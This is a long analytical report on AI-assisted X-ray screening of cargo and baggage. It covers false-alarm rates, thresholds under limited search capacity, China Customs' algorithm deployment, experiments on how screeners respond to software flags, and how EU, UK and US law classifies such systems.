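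A port can sometimes reduce false alarms without changing the threshold. *Analysis of the Frequency and Detectability of Objects Resembling Nuclear/Radiological Threats* (2019) counted how often ordinary cargo images contain dense objects as large as a nuclear threat. In about 0.7% of containers, the largest such object was part of the container's own frame, which the image processing had failed to remove. At the example port, this kind of fault would cause about 700 false alarms a year, and the port should lose few or no finds by fixing it.

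### Low base rates and the US referral figures

With the software's false alarm rate set at 5%, the PPV is 22% if 2% of scanned items contain contraband, 2.7% if 0.2% do, and 0.3% if 0.02% do. The example port's 0.2% is within the range that some ports have reported, at least for hidden people. *Comparing Decison Support Tools for Cargo Screening Processes* (2013) reports that about 900,000 lorries passed through Calais in the year to April 2008, and roughly 0.4% had people hidden in them. *Modelling and Analysing Cargo Screening Processes* (2013) cites a later UK Border Agency figure, which is that about 0.2% of the vehicles checked there had people hidden in them.

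The US portals that scan vehicles before the inspection booth seem to produce far fewer seizures per referral. GAO reports that their scans led to almost 28,000 referrals of passenger vehicles and over 15,000 of commercial vehicles in fiscal 2024. Between May 2024 and May 2025, the portals were involved in 48 seizures from passenger vehicles and 34 from commercial ones. That is roughly one seizure for every 580 passenger referrals and every 440 commercial ones.

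These ratios are rough. The two periods overlap by only five months, and GAO doesn't explain how CBP decides that a portal was "involved" in a seizure. Some referrals may have ended with a check by a dog or a density meter instead of a full search. The referrals also came after officers had reviewed the images, so they can't be used to judge how well software would do.

A low base rate could explain most of the low yield. CBP scanned about 6 million passenger vehicles at the southwest border in fiscal 2024, or 8% of the total. Even if only a million of those went through the new portals, 48 seizures would be about one per 20,000 scans, although officers must also have missed some contraband. By contrast, from fiscal 2017 to 2021, about 2% of all passenger vehicles went through a scanner in secondary inspection, and CBP attributed over 90% of its drug seizures to those scans.

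Under the cost rule, the portal referrals are justified on average if a seizure is worth more than the cost of 440 or 580 referrals. Commercial seizures averaged about 280 kilograms of drugs and passenger seizures about 23, so the case for referrals looks much stronger for trucks. The least suspicious referrals are worth less than the average one, and CBP would need to record how suspicious each image looked to work out whether those are justified.

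Benchmark results need the same correction. *CRaFT-XDet* (2026), a preprint on detecting prohibited items in security X-rays such as baggage images, reports 1,697 correct detections, 521 false alarms and 110 misses, giving a precision (another name for PPV) of 77%. It argues that moderate precision is acceptable because a false alarm only triggers an inspection. If the test set had as many clean images as images with a threat, and all the false alarms came from the clean ones, the false-alarm rate would be 29%. At the example port, that rate would mean nearly 29,000 needless searches a year and a PPV of 0.6%.

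### When the number of searches is fixed

Many ports can't search everything the cost rule justifies. Suppose the example port has staff for 2,000 searches a year, or 2% of its scans. The software's 5% setting produces 5,130 flags. If officers search these as they arrive until the day's capacity runs out, they find about 55 items. If the port raises the threshold until the software produces only 2,000 flags, officers find 107 items for the same search cost, because they no longer search weak flags that happened to come first.

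*Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (Hassanzadeh, Dervovic and colleagues, 2021) proves the general version of this for payment fraud, where a bank can investigate only a share k of transactions as they arrive. The best fixed threshold is the score that, on average, a share k of all transactions exceed. A port can find this value without any data on contraband, by sorting the scores from a recent period and setting the threshold where the top 2% begins. The cost rule is harder to apply because it needs scores that have been checked against outcomes.

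The port can still use the cost rule to check whether 2,000 searches are enough. At that capacity, the flagged item least likely to contain contraband has a 1.7% chance of containing it. If a find is worth $50,000, one more search would return about $845 on average and cost $500. The port should add search staff until the chance at the threshold falls to 1%, which happens at about 3,480 searches. It shouldn't lower the threshold further just to keep the teams busy.

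Traffic also varies from day to day, while the number of search teams may stay the same. On a day with twice the normal traffic, the port can search only 1% of scans, and raising the threshold to match cuts sensitivity from 54% to 42%. If it instead left the threshold alone and searched flags in order of arrival, it would catch only 27%. On a day with half the normal traffic, it can lower the threshold, search 4% of scans and catch 66%. Even with the threshold adjusted, smugglers who can choose their day will prefer a busy one, so a port should also try to move staff to the peaks.

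Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested thresholds that change during the day, depending on how many inspections and how much time remain. If few inspections are left in the morning, only a very high score justifies using one, and the threshold falls as the day goes on. On a public set of over a million online transactions, this rule came very close to the best possible result, which requires waiting until the end of the day and inspecting the highest scores. Payments and trucks approaching a booth cannot wait that long, but containers that stand in a yard for a day may well be able to, and a port could then sort them by score and search from the top. The researchers assumed that inspectors never make mistakes and used data in which between 1.5% and 8% of transactions are fraudulent, far more than the share of contraband at the example port.

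A threshold that varies with capacity needs a minimum probability. *PixSim* (2026), a preprint describing a simulator of payment fraud, compares two policies that tighten as the analysts' queue grows. One always flags a set share of the latest scores, and the other flags anything above a set probability. With a good scoring model and half the usual number of analysts, the share of losses was 0.40 under the first policy and 0.31 under the second. The first policy did better only when the scoring model had become too poor for its probabilities to be useful. This suggests that a port should set its threshold by capacity but never let it fall below C ÷ B, even on a quiet day. The same would apply to the UK's planned capacity-linked thresholds.

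The same teams usually search the items that officers refer and those that the software flags. If the example port can do 4,000 searches and its officers already refer 3,114 items, that leaves 886 for items flagged only by the software. Assuming independent errors, those searches would add about 33 finds to the officers' 120. To stay within 886 searches, the software's false-alarm rate has to be about 0.9%, far below the port's initial 5%.

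### Several algorithms on one image

Customs software often consists of many separate algorithms, each looking for one kind of item or checking one kind of cargo. If an image counts as flagged when any of them raises an alarm, their false alarms add up. For n algorithms with independent errors, each with a false-alarm rate f:

combined false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If twenty algorithms each wrongly flag 1% of clean images, and their errors are independent, together they wrongly flag 18.2%. At the example port, that is about 18,200 false alarms a year, compared with 998 from a single algorithm. To keep the combined rate at 5%, each of the twenty would have to stay below 0.26%. Real algorithms make some of the same mistakes, which lowers the combined rate. If all twenty flagged exactly the same clean images, it would still be 1%. Because the rate depends on this overlap, a port has to measure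 it on its own traffic.

At the other extreme, the rule in Young and colleagues' example rejects a container only if all three sensors raise an alarm. This makes little sense for algorithms that look for different things, since a pistol detector isn't designed to detect cigarettes.

The cost rule can also help decide whether to run an algorithm at all. A twentieth algorithm with a 1% false-alarm rate adds about 825 false alarms a year to those from the other nineteen. If a search must have at least a 1% chance of success, the new algorithm has to find at least 9 items a year that nothing else would have found. An ivory detector might find that many at one port and none at another.

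### How China Customs lets its districts choose

China has built one of the largest systems of this kind and had to deal with this problem. The General Administration of China Customs began studying AI for image analysis in 2014, when freight was growing faster than its staff, and launched its main project in 2017, according to its paper *Automating image analysis* (2024). By June 2024, the system was running on hundreds of scanners for containers, vehicles, trains, baggage and mail.

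The system has two groups of algorithms. Prohibition algorithms look for items such as knives and firearms, and run on every image. Recognition algorithms check whether the goods match the declaration, and the system runs only those relevant to the declared goods. This selection is essential because there are so many algorithms. The World Customs Organization's *Case study on the adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2026) reports more than 1,000 goods-identification algorithms for large scanners. If all of them ran on each image with independent false-alarm rates of 1%, nearly every image would set off a false alarm.

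At first, headquarters trained the algorithms on goods grouped by the first eight digits of their tariff code and sent every algorithm with a recognition accuracy above 95% to all its scanners nationwide. But goods under the same code could look very different, so an algorithm recognised some of them less accurately than others. Running several algorithms on the same image also increased the false-alarm rate. The 95% standard did little to prevent this, because an algorithm with 95% accuracy may still flag 5% of clean images, and twenty independent algorithms at that rate would together flag 64%.

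Headquarters responded by letting the regional offices, called customs districts, choose algorithms according to their local risks. Districts removed algorithms that a port didn't need, and withdrew those that it needed but that weren't accurate enough until developers had modified and tested them. Headquarters also withdrew algorithms with many false alarms, analysed the causes and reported them to the technical teams. Updated algorithms went back into the system for another test.

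Every port should run the mature algorithms in a national database, while district databases hold versions adapted to local conditions, which must still meet national requirements. China Customs also built a more detailed goods database, using ten-digit codes and regional information such as product specifications. It first tried the arrangement in several districts, assigning a group of experts to each, and set up a platform through which districts could send labelled images and get help from headquarters.

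China Customs reports that accuracy on large scanners then rose by about 5% and false-alarm rates fell by about 8%. On CT scanners, which produce 3D images of baggage and parcels, accuracy rose by nearly 6% and false alarms fell by nearly 5%. Running fewer algorithms also freed space on local servers and shortened computing time.

The direction of these changes is plausible, but their size is impossible to judge. China Customs gives no starting values and doesn't say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If the false-alarm rate on large scanners had been 10%, a relative fall of 8% would leave it at 9.2%, or about 9,200 false alarms at the example port, while a fall of eight percentage points would leave it at 2%, or about 2,000. "Accuracy" could mean recognising declared goods correctly or finding contraband, and the false-alarm rate could be a share of clean images or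 a share of all alarms. The account also omits the number of ports, the period, and any comparison with districts that kept the old arrangement.

The World Customs Organization repeats almost the same figures. It compiled its case study from what Chinese officials told a visiting mission in late 2024 and states that the content doesn't reflect its own views, so the figures have no independent confirmation. According to the case study, the software is as accurate as officers with two to three years' experience, and some local offices now need 57% fewer staff for this work. It gives no false-alarm rate for the software or the officers. China Customs also credits the system's alarms with detecting more than 20,000 smuggling attempts between 2022 and June 2024, but nobody can calculate the PPV without the total number of alarms.

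Neither account discusses the risk that, under local selection, a district may drop an algorithm because its officers have never found that kind of contraband. They may have missed it, or smugglers may move to the port once the algorithm is gone. The district could reduce this risk by continuing to run the algorithm on stored images without raising alarms, and by checking a few of the highest-scoring images each month. For firearms and similar items, it seems right to keep the algorithm on nationally even where it finds very little, because a single find is so valuable.

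### Measuring detection within a false-alarm budget

The most useful figure for a port is how much contraband the software detects at the number of false alarms the port can handle. *Non-Intrusive Multimodal AI Framework for Detecting Hazardous Misdeclared Cargo in Maritime Containers* (Chandran, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, proposes sensitivity at fixed false-alarm rates as the main measure, because ports have a finite budget for secondary inspection and need a predictable workload. The preprint sets out an evaluation plan and has no results yet.

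A preprint on insurance, *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), applies a similar idea to money laundering. It measures the share of true cases among the top 2%, 4% and 6% of a ranked list, and gives the middle figure half the weight in a combined score. The insurer wouldn't disclose its exact capacity but considered this range realistic. Under the signal detection model, the example port's software would catch 54%, 66% and 73% of the contraband at these three cutoffs. Reporting results at several cutoffs makes sense for ports too, because their capacity changes.

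Other work fixes the detection rate instead. *From Simulation to Real Scans* (2026), a preprint on scanning cargo with muons (particles produced by cosmic rays) rather than X-rays, uses the false-alarm rate at 95% detection as one of its measures. It links this rate to the share of normal cargo that would be sent to secondary inspection unnecessarily. For the example port's software, the rate would be 30%, the same setting as in the sorted queue of the previous section. The measure suits that use, where the software only clears images. If every alarm led to a search, however, the port would have to search nearly 30,000 clean items a year, which no port could do.

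Many studies instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random image with an anomaly scores higher than a random normal one. AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that a port could never use. One variant in *Enhancing GANomaly Based Anomaly Detection*, a study of cargo X-rays, reached an AUC of 0.75, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.96 under the bell-curve model. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, software with this d′ would find about 17 of the example port's 200 items, compared with 88 for the port's own software. Actual scores may not follow bell curves, especially among the highest scores, so a port comparing products should ask each vendor for the sensitivity at the port's false-alarm budget, with the threshold set on ordinary scans from the port's own lanes.

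## Showing flags so that officers use them well

How officers respond to a flag also affects what the port finds. An officer may overrule a correct flag, accept a wrong one, look only at the boxed area, or read unflagged images less carefully. The controlled experiments described here come mostly from airport baggage screening, where software draws a red frame around anything that may be an explosive. Unless otherwise noted, the figures are for bags. The end of the section covers what may differ for cargo.

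### Ignoring flags that are usually wrong

In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (2020), Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger gave 122 airport screeners a simulated baggage task with three versions of explosives detection software. The table's settings and results come from *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of the Swiss security research centre CASRA, and d′ is calculated from the first two columns. Compliance is the share of flagged bags that screeners called suspicious.

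| Software version | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | PPV | d′ | Compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical of airports at the time | 86% | 20% | 0.3 | 1.92 | 28% |
| Higher threshold | 60% | 5% | 0.5 | 1.90 | 48% |
| Active for only a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.3 | 0.84 | 32% |

Whichever version they used, screeners found 79–88% of complete bombs, which have wires and a detonator. They had more trouble with bare explosives, which often look like a harmless organic mass. With the 20% false-alarm rate, they ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, so screeners and software together found fewer bare explosives than the software had flagged. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have seen many false alarms start to dismiss true ones.

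Compliance in the table closely follows PPV, but this is weaker evidence for the effect than it looks. If screeners always acted on 70% of true alarms and 10% of false ones, their compliance would be 28% at a PPV of 0.3 and 40% at a PPV of 0.5, because more of the alarms would be true. More than half of the gap between 28% and 48% could therefore arise without any change in how screeners treat an alarm. The ignored alarms on bare explosives are better evidence that screeners made poor use of the software.

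In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) reported true and false alarms separately. They tested 100 screeners on detecting bombs built into laptops and other electronic devices, and analysed data from 98. Some screeners saw the devices in trays and others in packed bags. Both groups had software that flagged 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 harmless images, so 26% of its flags were correct (the PPV).

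| Result | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True flags that screeners acted on | 58% | 46% |
| False flags that screeners acted on | 13% | 8% |
| Unflagged bombs that screeners found | 40% | 18% |
| All bombs found (calculated from the rows above) | 54% | 39% |

The software alone would have found 75% of the bombs. Screeners in the tray group found more bombs than a third group that had trays but no software, so the flags helped them, but much less than they could have. No group read packed bags without software, so the study can't show whether flags helped with packed bags.

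Screeners in the tray group dismissed 42% of the correct flags, yet their overall compliance works out at 25%, almost exactly the PPV. A manager who saw only the compliance figure might conclude that they judged the flags perfectly. Compliance also counts images that officers would have called suspicious without the flag. At the example port, officers who never looked at the flags would still call 234 of the 5,130 flagged images suspicious. Their compliance would be 4.6%, which is above the PPV of 2.7%.

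Dismissing flags also keeps false alarms down. In the 2020 experiment, according to CASRA, screeners cleared most of the software's false alarms, and the combined false-alarm rate of screeners and software was only slightly higher than that of screeners alone. The combined rate was about the same whether the software wrongly flagged 20% of bags or 5%.

### Accepting a wrong flag

The opposite error, searching something only because the software flagged it, was less common in these tests. Screeners in the 2022 experiment acted on 13% of false flags for trays and 8% for bags, and they would have called some of those images suspicious without the flag. Still, the software nearly doubled the tray group's overall false-alarm rate.

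People seem to check flags less carefully when the software is rarely wrong. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five online experiments run at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, with more than 1,400 participants in the analysis. Participants looked for a perfect T among ten letters, most of them T shapes with an off-centre crossbar, while simulated software drew a box around the supposed target. The experiments didn't involve officers or X-ray images.

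Participants could catch a false alarm just by looking at the letter in the box. In the second experiment, nearly everyone did this when the software was right half the time, but significantly fewer did when it was right 95% of the time. In the third, which used less experienced online workers, some people accepted nearly every false alarm. They also answered faster when they were wrong, which suggests that they hadn't checked.

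Flags can also make a reader more willing to call any image suspicious. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, compared 30 certified screeners with 30 students with no screening experience. Half of each group had software to help them find guns and knives. The students' d′ was 1.49 with the software and 1.15 without it. The screeners' d′ was 2.33 with it and 2.29 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

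The screeners' criterion, however, fell from 0.43 to 0.17. Under the signal detection model, this means they went from finding about 76% of the weapons with 6% false alarms to about 84% with 9%. Half of the images in this experiment contained a weapon. Guns and knives are also fairly easy for professionals to find, so flags might help experienced officers more with difficult contraband.

### Stopping at the flagged area

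A flag can mark the wrong place even when the image contains contraband. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, studied what happens when explosives detection software draws a frame around a harmless object in a bag that has a gun or knife elsewhere. They tested 112 screeners and analysed data from 99. Each screener saw 534 images, including 64 bombs, 32 guns and 32 knives, and the software correctly flagged 48 of the bombs.

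The software also made 32 wrong flags, and the groups differed only in where these flags appeared. One group saw all of them on harmless bags, another saw all of them in the wrong place on bags with guns or knives, and a third saw half of each kind. The second and third groups found about 8 percentage points fewer knives than the first. There was no comparable difference for bombs.

The eight-point loss is an average over all the knife images. In the group where every wrong flag was misplaced, only half of the knife images had a misplaced flag. If the other half were unaffected, screeners must have lost about 16 points on the images with a misplaced flag. For guns, which are easier to see, the only significant difference was a lower detection rate in the group with both kinds of wrong flag.

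One possible explanation is that screeners check the framed object, decide it is harmless, and stop searching. But response times did not differ between the groups, so there is no direct sign of shorter searches. The frame may instead distract screeners, who then look at the knife without recognising it. Huegli and colleagues suggest using eye tracking to find out which explanation is right.

In customs, the result matters most for software that looks for one kind of item. A box around a supposed pistol could draw an officer's attention away from cigarettes at the other end of the trailer. The flag would count as a false alarm in the software's statistics, even though it also contributed to the officer missing the cigarettes.

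### Missing rare contraband in unflagged images

People tend to miss targets that seldom appear, even without software. At the example port, only about one in 1,600 of the images the software doesn't flag contains contraband. An officer who reads 150 of these images a day would get one that contains contraband about every 11 working days, and would probably miss the contraband in some of them.

In the letter experiments, the software's misses were much harder to catch than its false alarms. Participants without software found about 74% of the targets. With software that was right 90% of the time, participants in the second experiment found only 52% of the targets the software missed. These participants were workers with better track records, so lower ability is unlikely to explain the difference. Matzen and colleagues still found that overall accuracy rose with the quality of the software,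 because its correct answers outweighed the extra misses.

Screeners in the 2022 airport experiment missed 60% of the bombs in trays and 82% of the bombs in bags when the software had not flagged them. Huegli and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance on the software. That may be right, but each screener saw only four unflagged bombs, and bombs in packed bags are hard to see anyway. Without a group that screened the same bags without the software, we can't tell how much of the 82% was due to over-reliance and how much to difficulty.

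Targets were far more common in these experiments than in real traffic. Explosives appeared in 4.2% of the images in the 2022 study and 12% in the 2025 one, and 60% of the letter images had a target. Huegli and colleagues expect misplaced flags to do more harm at real checkpoints because prohibited items are rarer there.

### How these errors show in an officer's record

Each of these errors leaves a different pattern, provided that the port records what the officer marked and how long the reading took.

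| Error | Pattern to look for |
| --- | --- |
| Ignoring correct flags | The officer passes flagged images that turn out to contain contraband, and spends less time on flagged images after a run of false alarms |
| Accepting wrong flags | The officer quickly refers flagged items that turn out to be clean, and marks the same object as the software |
| Stopping at the flagged area | Searches or test items reveal contraband outside the box, while the officer marked only the boxed object or passed the image |
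| Missing rare contraband | On unflagged images, the officer's finds and false alarms both fall over time, which means that the criterion has risen while d′ may be unchanged |

The patterns can be misleading if the port compares all flagged images with all unflagged ones. Flagged images are more suspicious on average, so even an officer who ignores the software will refer them more often. To see whether flags influence an officer's decisions, the port has to compare similar images with and without a visible flag.

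Most ports will also have too few cases to judge an individual officer. An officer who reads 20,000 images a year at the example port sees about 40 items with contraband, 28 of them flagged. If that officer acts on 58% of the correct flags, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. The real margin is wider because nobody searches most of the items the officer passes. Results for a whole team, or from test images, are more reliable.

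Asking officers whether they trust the software is no substitute for measuring how often they follow its flags. Chavaillaz and colleagues found a correlation close to zero between trust ratings and compliance among the 12 certified screeners they could include, and Huegli and colleagues found no significant correlation among 59 screeners in 2022.

### Box, whole-image alarm or score

A box saves time by showing the officer where to look, which should matter more in a trailer than in a handbag. Matzen and colleagues chose boxes for their letter task because people in their earlier experiment had done better with boxes than with other ways of showing the software's output. However, Huegli and colleagues cite an older baggage experiment in which students benefited from correct boxes but missed most of the knives when the box was misplaced.

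An alarm on the whole image avoids pointing at the wrong object, but gives the officer less help than one that marks a specific object. Chavaillaz and colleagues offered both kinds and let participants switch between them or turn the software off. Three of the 15 screeners who had the software never used it. Because participants chose their own display, the study can't show which one works better.

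For cargo, a box seems the better default when the software has found a specific object. A whole-image alarm may work better for an anomaly that extends over half the load. A port could also show the box only after the officer has looked over the full image once, although none of these experiments tested that.

The evidence on scores is limited. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared a simple "danger" or "safe" message with a four-level version that added "warning" and "possible safe". The 18 graduate students in the analysis looked at simulated subway baggage with software that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Results with the two displays did not differ significantly at 70% or 80%. At 90%, students with the four-level display had a d′ of 1.87, lower than with the simple message and lower than the software's own 2.56.

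Only six students worked at each accuracy level, so a repeat of the study could easily give a different result. Zhou also excluded one participant whose accuracy had fallen below the software's, which makes people look better than they should in the comparison with software alone. In interviews, students with the 70% accurate software said they wanted more information from it, while those with the 90% accurate software were willing to follow its advice.

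Until a port has checked its software's graded scores against outcomes, it seems safer to show officers a yes-or-no flag with a short reason, such as "possible pistol" or "load differs from declaration", and keep the score in the log. Matzen and colleagues cite studies in which people followed software more readily when it displayed high confidence, so an unchecked score could make officers accept more wrong flags. There is a good argument for showing scores once the port has checked them, because an officer should give more weight to a flag that is right half the time than to one that is right once in 100 cases.

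### Before or after the officer's own reading

In all of the experiments above whose displays the researchers describe, the flag appeared together with the image. None of these experiments directly tested showing the flag after the officer's first verdict, so the argument for that order is based on how the errors arise.

Showing flags only after the officer has read the image once should help most when the software misses contraband or draws a box in the wrong place. An officer who doesn't yet know whether an image was flagged can't use the absence of a flag as a reason to read it quickly, and a misplaced box can't distract the officer during that first reading.

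Showing flags only after the officer has judged the image probably does little to stop officers from ignoring them, and could make that problem worse. The officer has already called the image clean and is likely to think, from experience, that the flag is wrong. A port that uses this order should give the officer a reason to look carefully again, for example by asking what harmless object explains the flag. The random split suggested earlier would show which order works better.

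### Instructions, training and feedback

Small differences in the wording of instructions can change what people check. In their fourth experiment, Matzen and colleagues told some participants that correctly identifying images without a target was the most important part of the task. They told others only to classify every image correctly. With software that was right 70% of the time, the first group found 51% of the targets that the software had missed, and the second group found 28%. When the software was right 90% of the time, the gap was smaller, at 38% against 30%.

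Participants treated the instruction as a reason to check images without a box, and so found targets there. In the fifth experiment, directly warning participants that the software might miss targets did not produce this improvement. A customs instruction should therefore probably describe an action, such as "search the whole image before you pass an unflagged truck". A warning such as "be aware that the software can miss things" leaves the officer to work out what to do.

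Hügli and colleagues recommend clear instructions on how to respond to an alarm whenever the PPV is below 0.5. The newsletter specifically advises sending every flagged bag to a secondary search. The 2022 and 2025 studies repeat this advice, but neither gave any group such an instruction. Screeners who must refer every flagged bag no longer resolve alarms themselves, so the main evidence for the rule comes from tests of automatic referral, discussed below.

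Telling people how accurate the software is does not solve the problem. Screeners in the 2022 experiment knew its detection and false-alarm rates and had practised on 56 images with feedback after each one, but they still ignored about half of the true alarms. Longer training might still help. Chavaillaz and colleagues cite a study of 5,717 airport screeners over four years, in which detection improved quickly during roughly the first 50 hours of computer-based training and more slowly after that.

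That training taught people to recognise prohibited items, not to judge flags, but the two skills are related, since screeners overruled fewer correct flags when the bomb was easier to see. Training should therefore concentrate on the kinds of contraband where officers most often overrule correct flags. It should also include images with a misplaced box and a second object elsewhere.

Feedback from real searches could do harm if the port passes all of it on to officers. About 36 out of every 37 flags at the example port are wrong, so officers would mostly learn that flags are false, which gives them no reason to look carefully at the next one. They also need to see correct flags that they or their colleagues overruled, with the contraband marked on the image. The experiments withheld feedback during the main task, so they can't show how much seeing these flags would help.

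### When to refer flagged items automatically

If officers overrule too many good flags, the port can send flagged items to a search without asking the officers. In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) compared this automatic referral with letting screeners resolve the alarms. Automatic referral improved detection of explosives but led to a slightly higher false-alarm rate, which they considered acceptable. According to CASRA, airports in most countries that use this kind of software already refer flagged items automatically.

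The 2022 experiment shows why searching every flagged tray appeals to airports. Screeners in the tray group found about 9 of the 16 bombs. If every flagged tray had been searched, and screeners had read the others as before, the total would have been nearly 14. Finding the 5 extra bombs would have taken about 30 extra searches of harmless items, or 6 for each bomb.

The same policy is much less efficient at the example port, where searching all 4,896 items that only the software marked leads to about 86 needless searches for each extra find. The PPV of those searches is 1.1%, just above the 1% needed in the earlier cost example.

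The case for automatic referral weakens further if officers can tell correct flags from false ones. Suppose they look again at those 4,896 images and refer half of the items with contraband and 13% of the clean ones. The flags they still overrule would include 28 items with contraband and about 4,210 clean ones, for a PPV of 0.7%. Automatic referral would no longer be worthwhile. The port should therefore search a random sample of the items whose flags officers overrule, and check whether enough of them contain contraband to justify the searches.

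The airport recommendation to refer every flag when the PPV is below 0.5 would cover nearly all customs software. It makes sense for bags because a second search takes little time, and CASRA cites simulations suggesting that checkpoints could resolve alarms on 5% of bags without extra staff. A container port where searches take two hours can't assume it has that capacity, and should limit automatic referral to the highest scores or to types of flag that officers are known to overrule wrongly. Officers should still read the whole image of a flagged item, since the software may have missed something else.

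### What may not carry over from bags to cargo

The base rate is the largest difference. The 2020 results imply that about 9% of the test images contained explosives. At a real checkpoint, CASRA puts the share at 1–2%, nearly all of it from covert tests and simulated threats that the authorities insert into the images. At that share, the same software's PPV would fall from 30% to 4–8%. The example port's PPV is lower still, so officers there would see more false alarms for each correct flag than any group in these experiments did, and may well ignore more of the correct flags.

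A trailer image takes longer to search than a bag image, so a correct box could save the officer more effort, but a misplaced box could also leave a larger area in which to miss something. With dense cargo, the officer also often can't tell whether a flag is right. Screeners overruled more correct flags when packed bags contained electronic devices, and mixed loads may have the same effect.

Reading time differs too. Screeners in the 2022 and 2025 experiments had at most 15 seconds per image, a limit many airports use. An officer with two minutes can check a flag against the manifest and still read the rest of the image, and should make fewer errors from haste. Lithuania's analysts have about half a minute per rail wagon, which is closer to airport conditions, though the image is far larger.

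Airport screeners also train on a limited set of prohibited items. Customs officers look for drugs, weapons, hidden people and goods that don't match the declaration, and they may never have seen a particular kind of concealment. The airport results suggest that people judge flags best when they know what the target looks like. Customs officers will therefore probably handle a pistol flag better than an anomaly flag on an unfamiliar load, so a port should measure its officers' responses to each type of flag separately.

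## Deciding who may make the final decision

Customs administrations that use image software often promise that an officer makes the final decision. "Final decision" can refer to any of four decisions, and software can make some of them while an officer makes the others.

| Decision | Who makes it now | Who suffers if it is wrong | What changes if software makes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clearing an image | Image reviewer | The public, if contraband gets through | Nobody looks at the image |
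| Referring an item | Image reviewer or primary officer | The trader or traveller who has to wait | A flag alone sends the item to secondary inspection |
| Opening an item | Officers in secondary inspection | The owner, whose goods may suffer damage | Officers have to search whatever the software marks |
| Seizing goods or penalising someone | Customs officers, usually with a right of appeal | The owner, importer or driver | Someone loses property or money before any official has judged the case |

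At a US land port, the officer in the booth can still refer a truck for further inspection after its image is cleared, so software that clears images removes only one of several checks. In a separate lane for empty containers, or on a parcel belt, the scan may be the only check, in which case clearing the image effectively releases the item.

The law gives officers the power to open and seize goods, in the UK through the Customs and Excise Management Act 1979. US customs officers can carry out routine searches at the border without suspicion. In *United States v. Flores-Montano* (2004), the Supreme Court held that this included removing and taking apart a car's fuel tank, although it left open whether very destructive searches need more justification. Because an officer may lawfully search a vehicle however unreliable the flag was, a port can't rely on the courts to catch unreliable flags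 from the screening software.

Customs normally seizes goods based on what officers found in the search. Software comes closest to making the final decision when customs corrects a declaration and charges duty based on the image alone. In such cases, an officer should first check the goods or ask the importer for an explanation.

### How EU law classifies the software

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as accuracy and human oversight. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including some in law enforcement (point 6) and some in migration, asylum and border control (point 7). Recital 59 excludes systems intended for customs authorities' administrative proceedings from the law-enforcement group.

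The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how the Commission would apply these lists. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the Commission published the draft on 19 May and invited comments until 23 June.

Under the draft, most cargo-screening software is not high-risk. The draft excludes from point 6 both software that detects weapons or suspicious parcels and customs systems that assess consignments. Customs authorities can count as law enforcement when they detect customs crimes, but even then their software is high-risk only if point 6 lists its use. The listed uses, such as profiling suspects, all concern people or evidence.

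Software that looks for hidden people is high-risk under point 7. The European Commission gives the example of a system that analyses sensor data to detect people in vehicles and alerts officers to carry out further checks. The Act's exemption for minor procedural or preparatory tasks doesn't cover such a system, because its alerts lead directly to action.

Many products fall between these examples. If a vendor sells one package that looks for both drugs and stowaways, the search for people could bring the whole package under the high-risk rules unless that part is genuinely separable. A general anomaly detector is harder to classify because it may flag people without being designed to. Its classification depends on the vendor's stated purpose, but a port that deliberately uses it to find stowaways could take on the vendor's duties. A risk score that combines the image with the driver's travel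 history is also hard to classify. Under the draft, a system can send a vehicle for inspection without triggering the high-risk rules, but marking a named traveller as a migration or security risk would trigger them.

A vendor can't avoid the high-risk rules just by requiring an officer to make the final decision on each result, because the Commission bases the classification on what the system is for.

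A 2026 amendment postponed these duties. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for border control and several other areas. Datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event. In the original Act, that later deadline applied to systems already on the market when the rules took effect.

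### Automated decisions about individuals

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) separately restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A law can authorise such decisions if it includes safeguards. An EU directive sets a similar rule for authorities that detect or prosecute crimes.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes this restriction for most personal data but keeps safeguards, including the chance to contest a decision and have a person intervene. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so a decision may still count as solely automated if a person merely clicks "approve".

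These rules protect individuals, so they hardly affect a container that one company ships to another. They matter more for a parcel addressed to a private person. An automatic seizure or fine would have a legal effect on that person, while automatic clearance would not harm them. It is unsettled whether an automatic referral that delays the parcel by a day has a "similarly significant" effect.

An officer's signature may not be enough to show that a person made the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), which concerned credit scoring, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. A customs administration whose officers almost always follow a risk score about a person could face the same argument.

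### The US test for high-impact AI

US federal rules give more weight to the officer's role. The Office of Management and Budget treats AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). CBP can therefore argue that an automated flag is not a principal basis if an officer reads every image.

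This argument is plausible for software that only adds a box to the image. CBP told FedScoop that its anomaly detection algorithms provide "computer-assisted analysis" to support officers. But in an April 2026 request listed by Govly (2026), CBP sought AI for "image adjudication", which sounds closer to making the decision. If software clears images that nobody reads, its output is the only basis for those clearances, and a missed weapon could affect safety.

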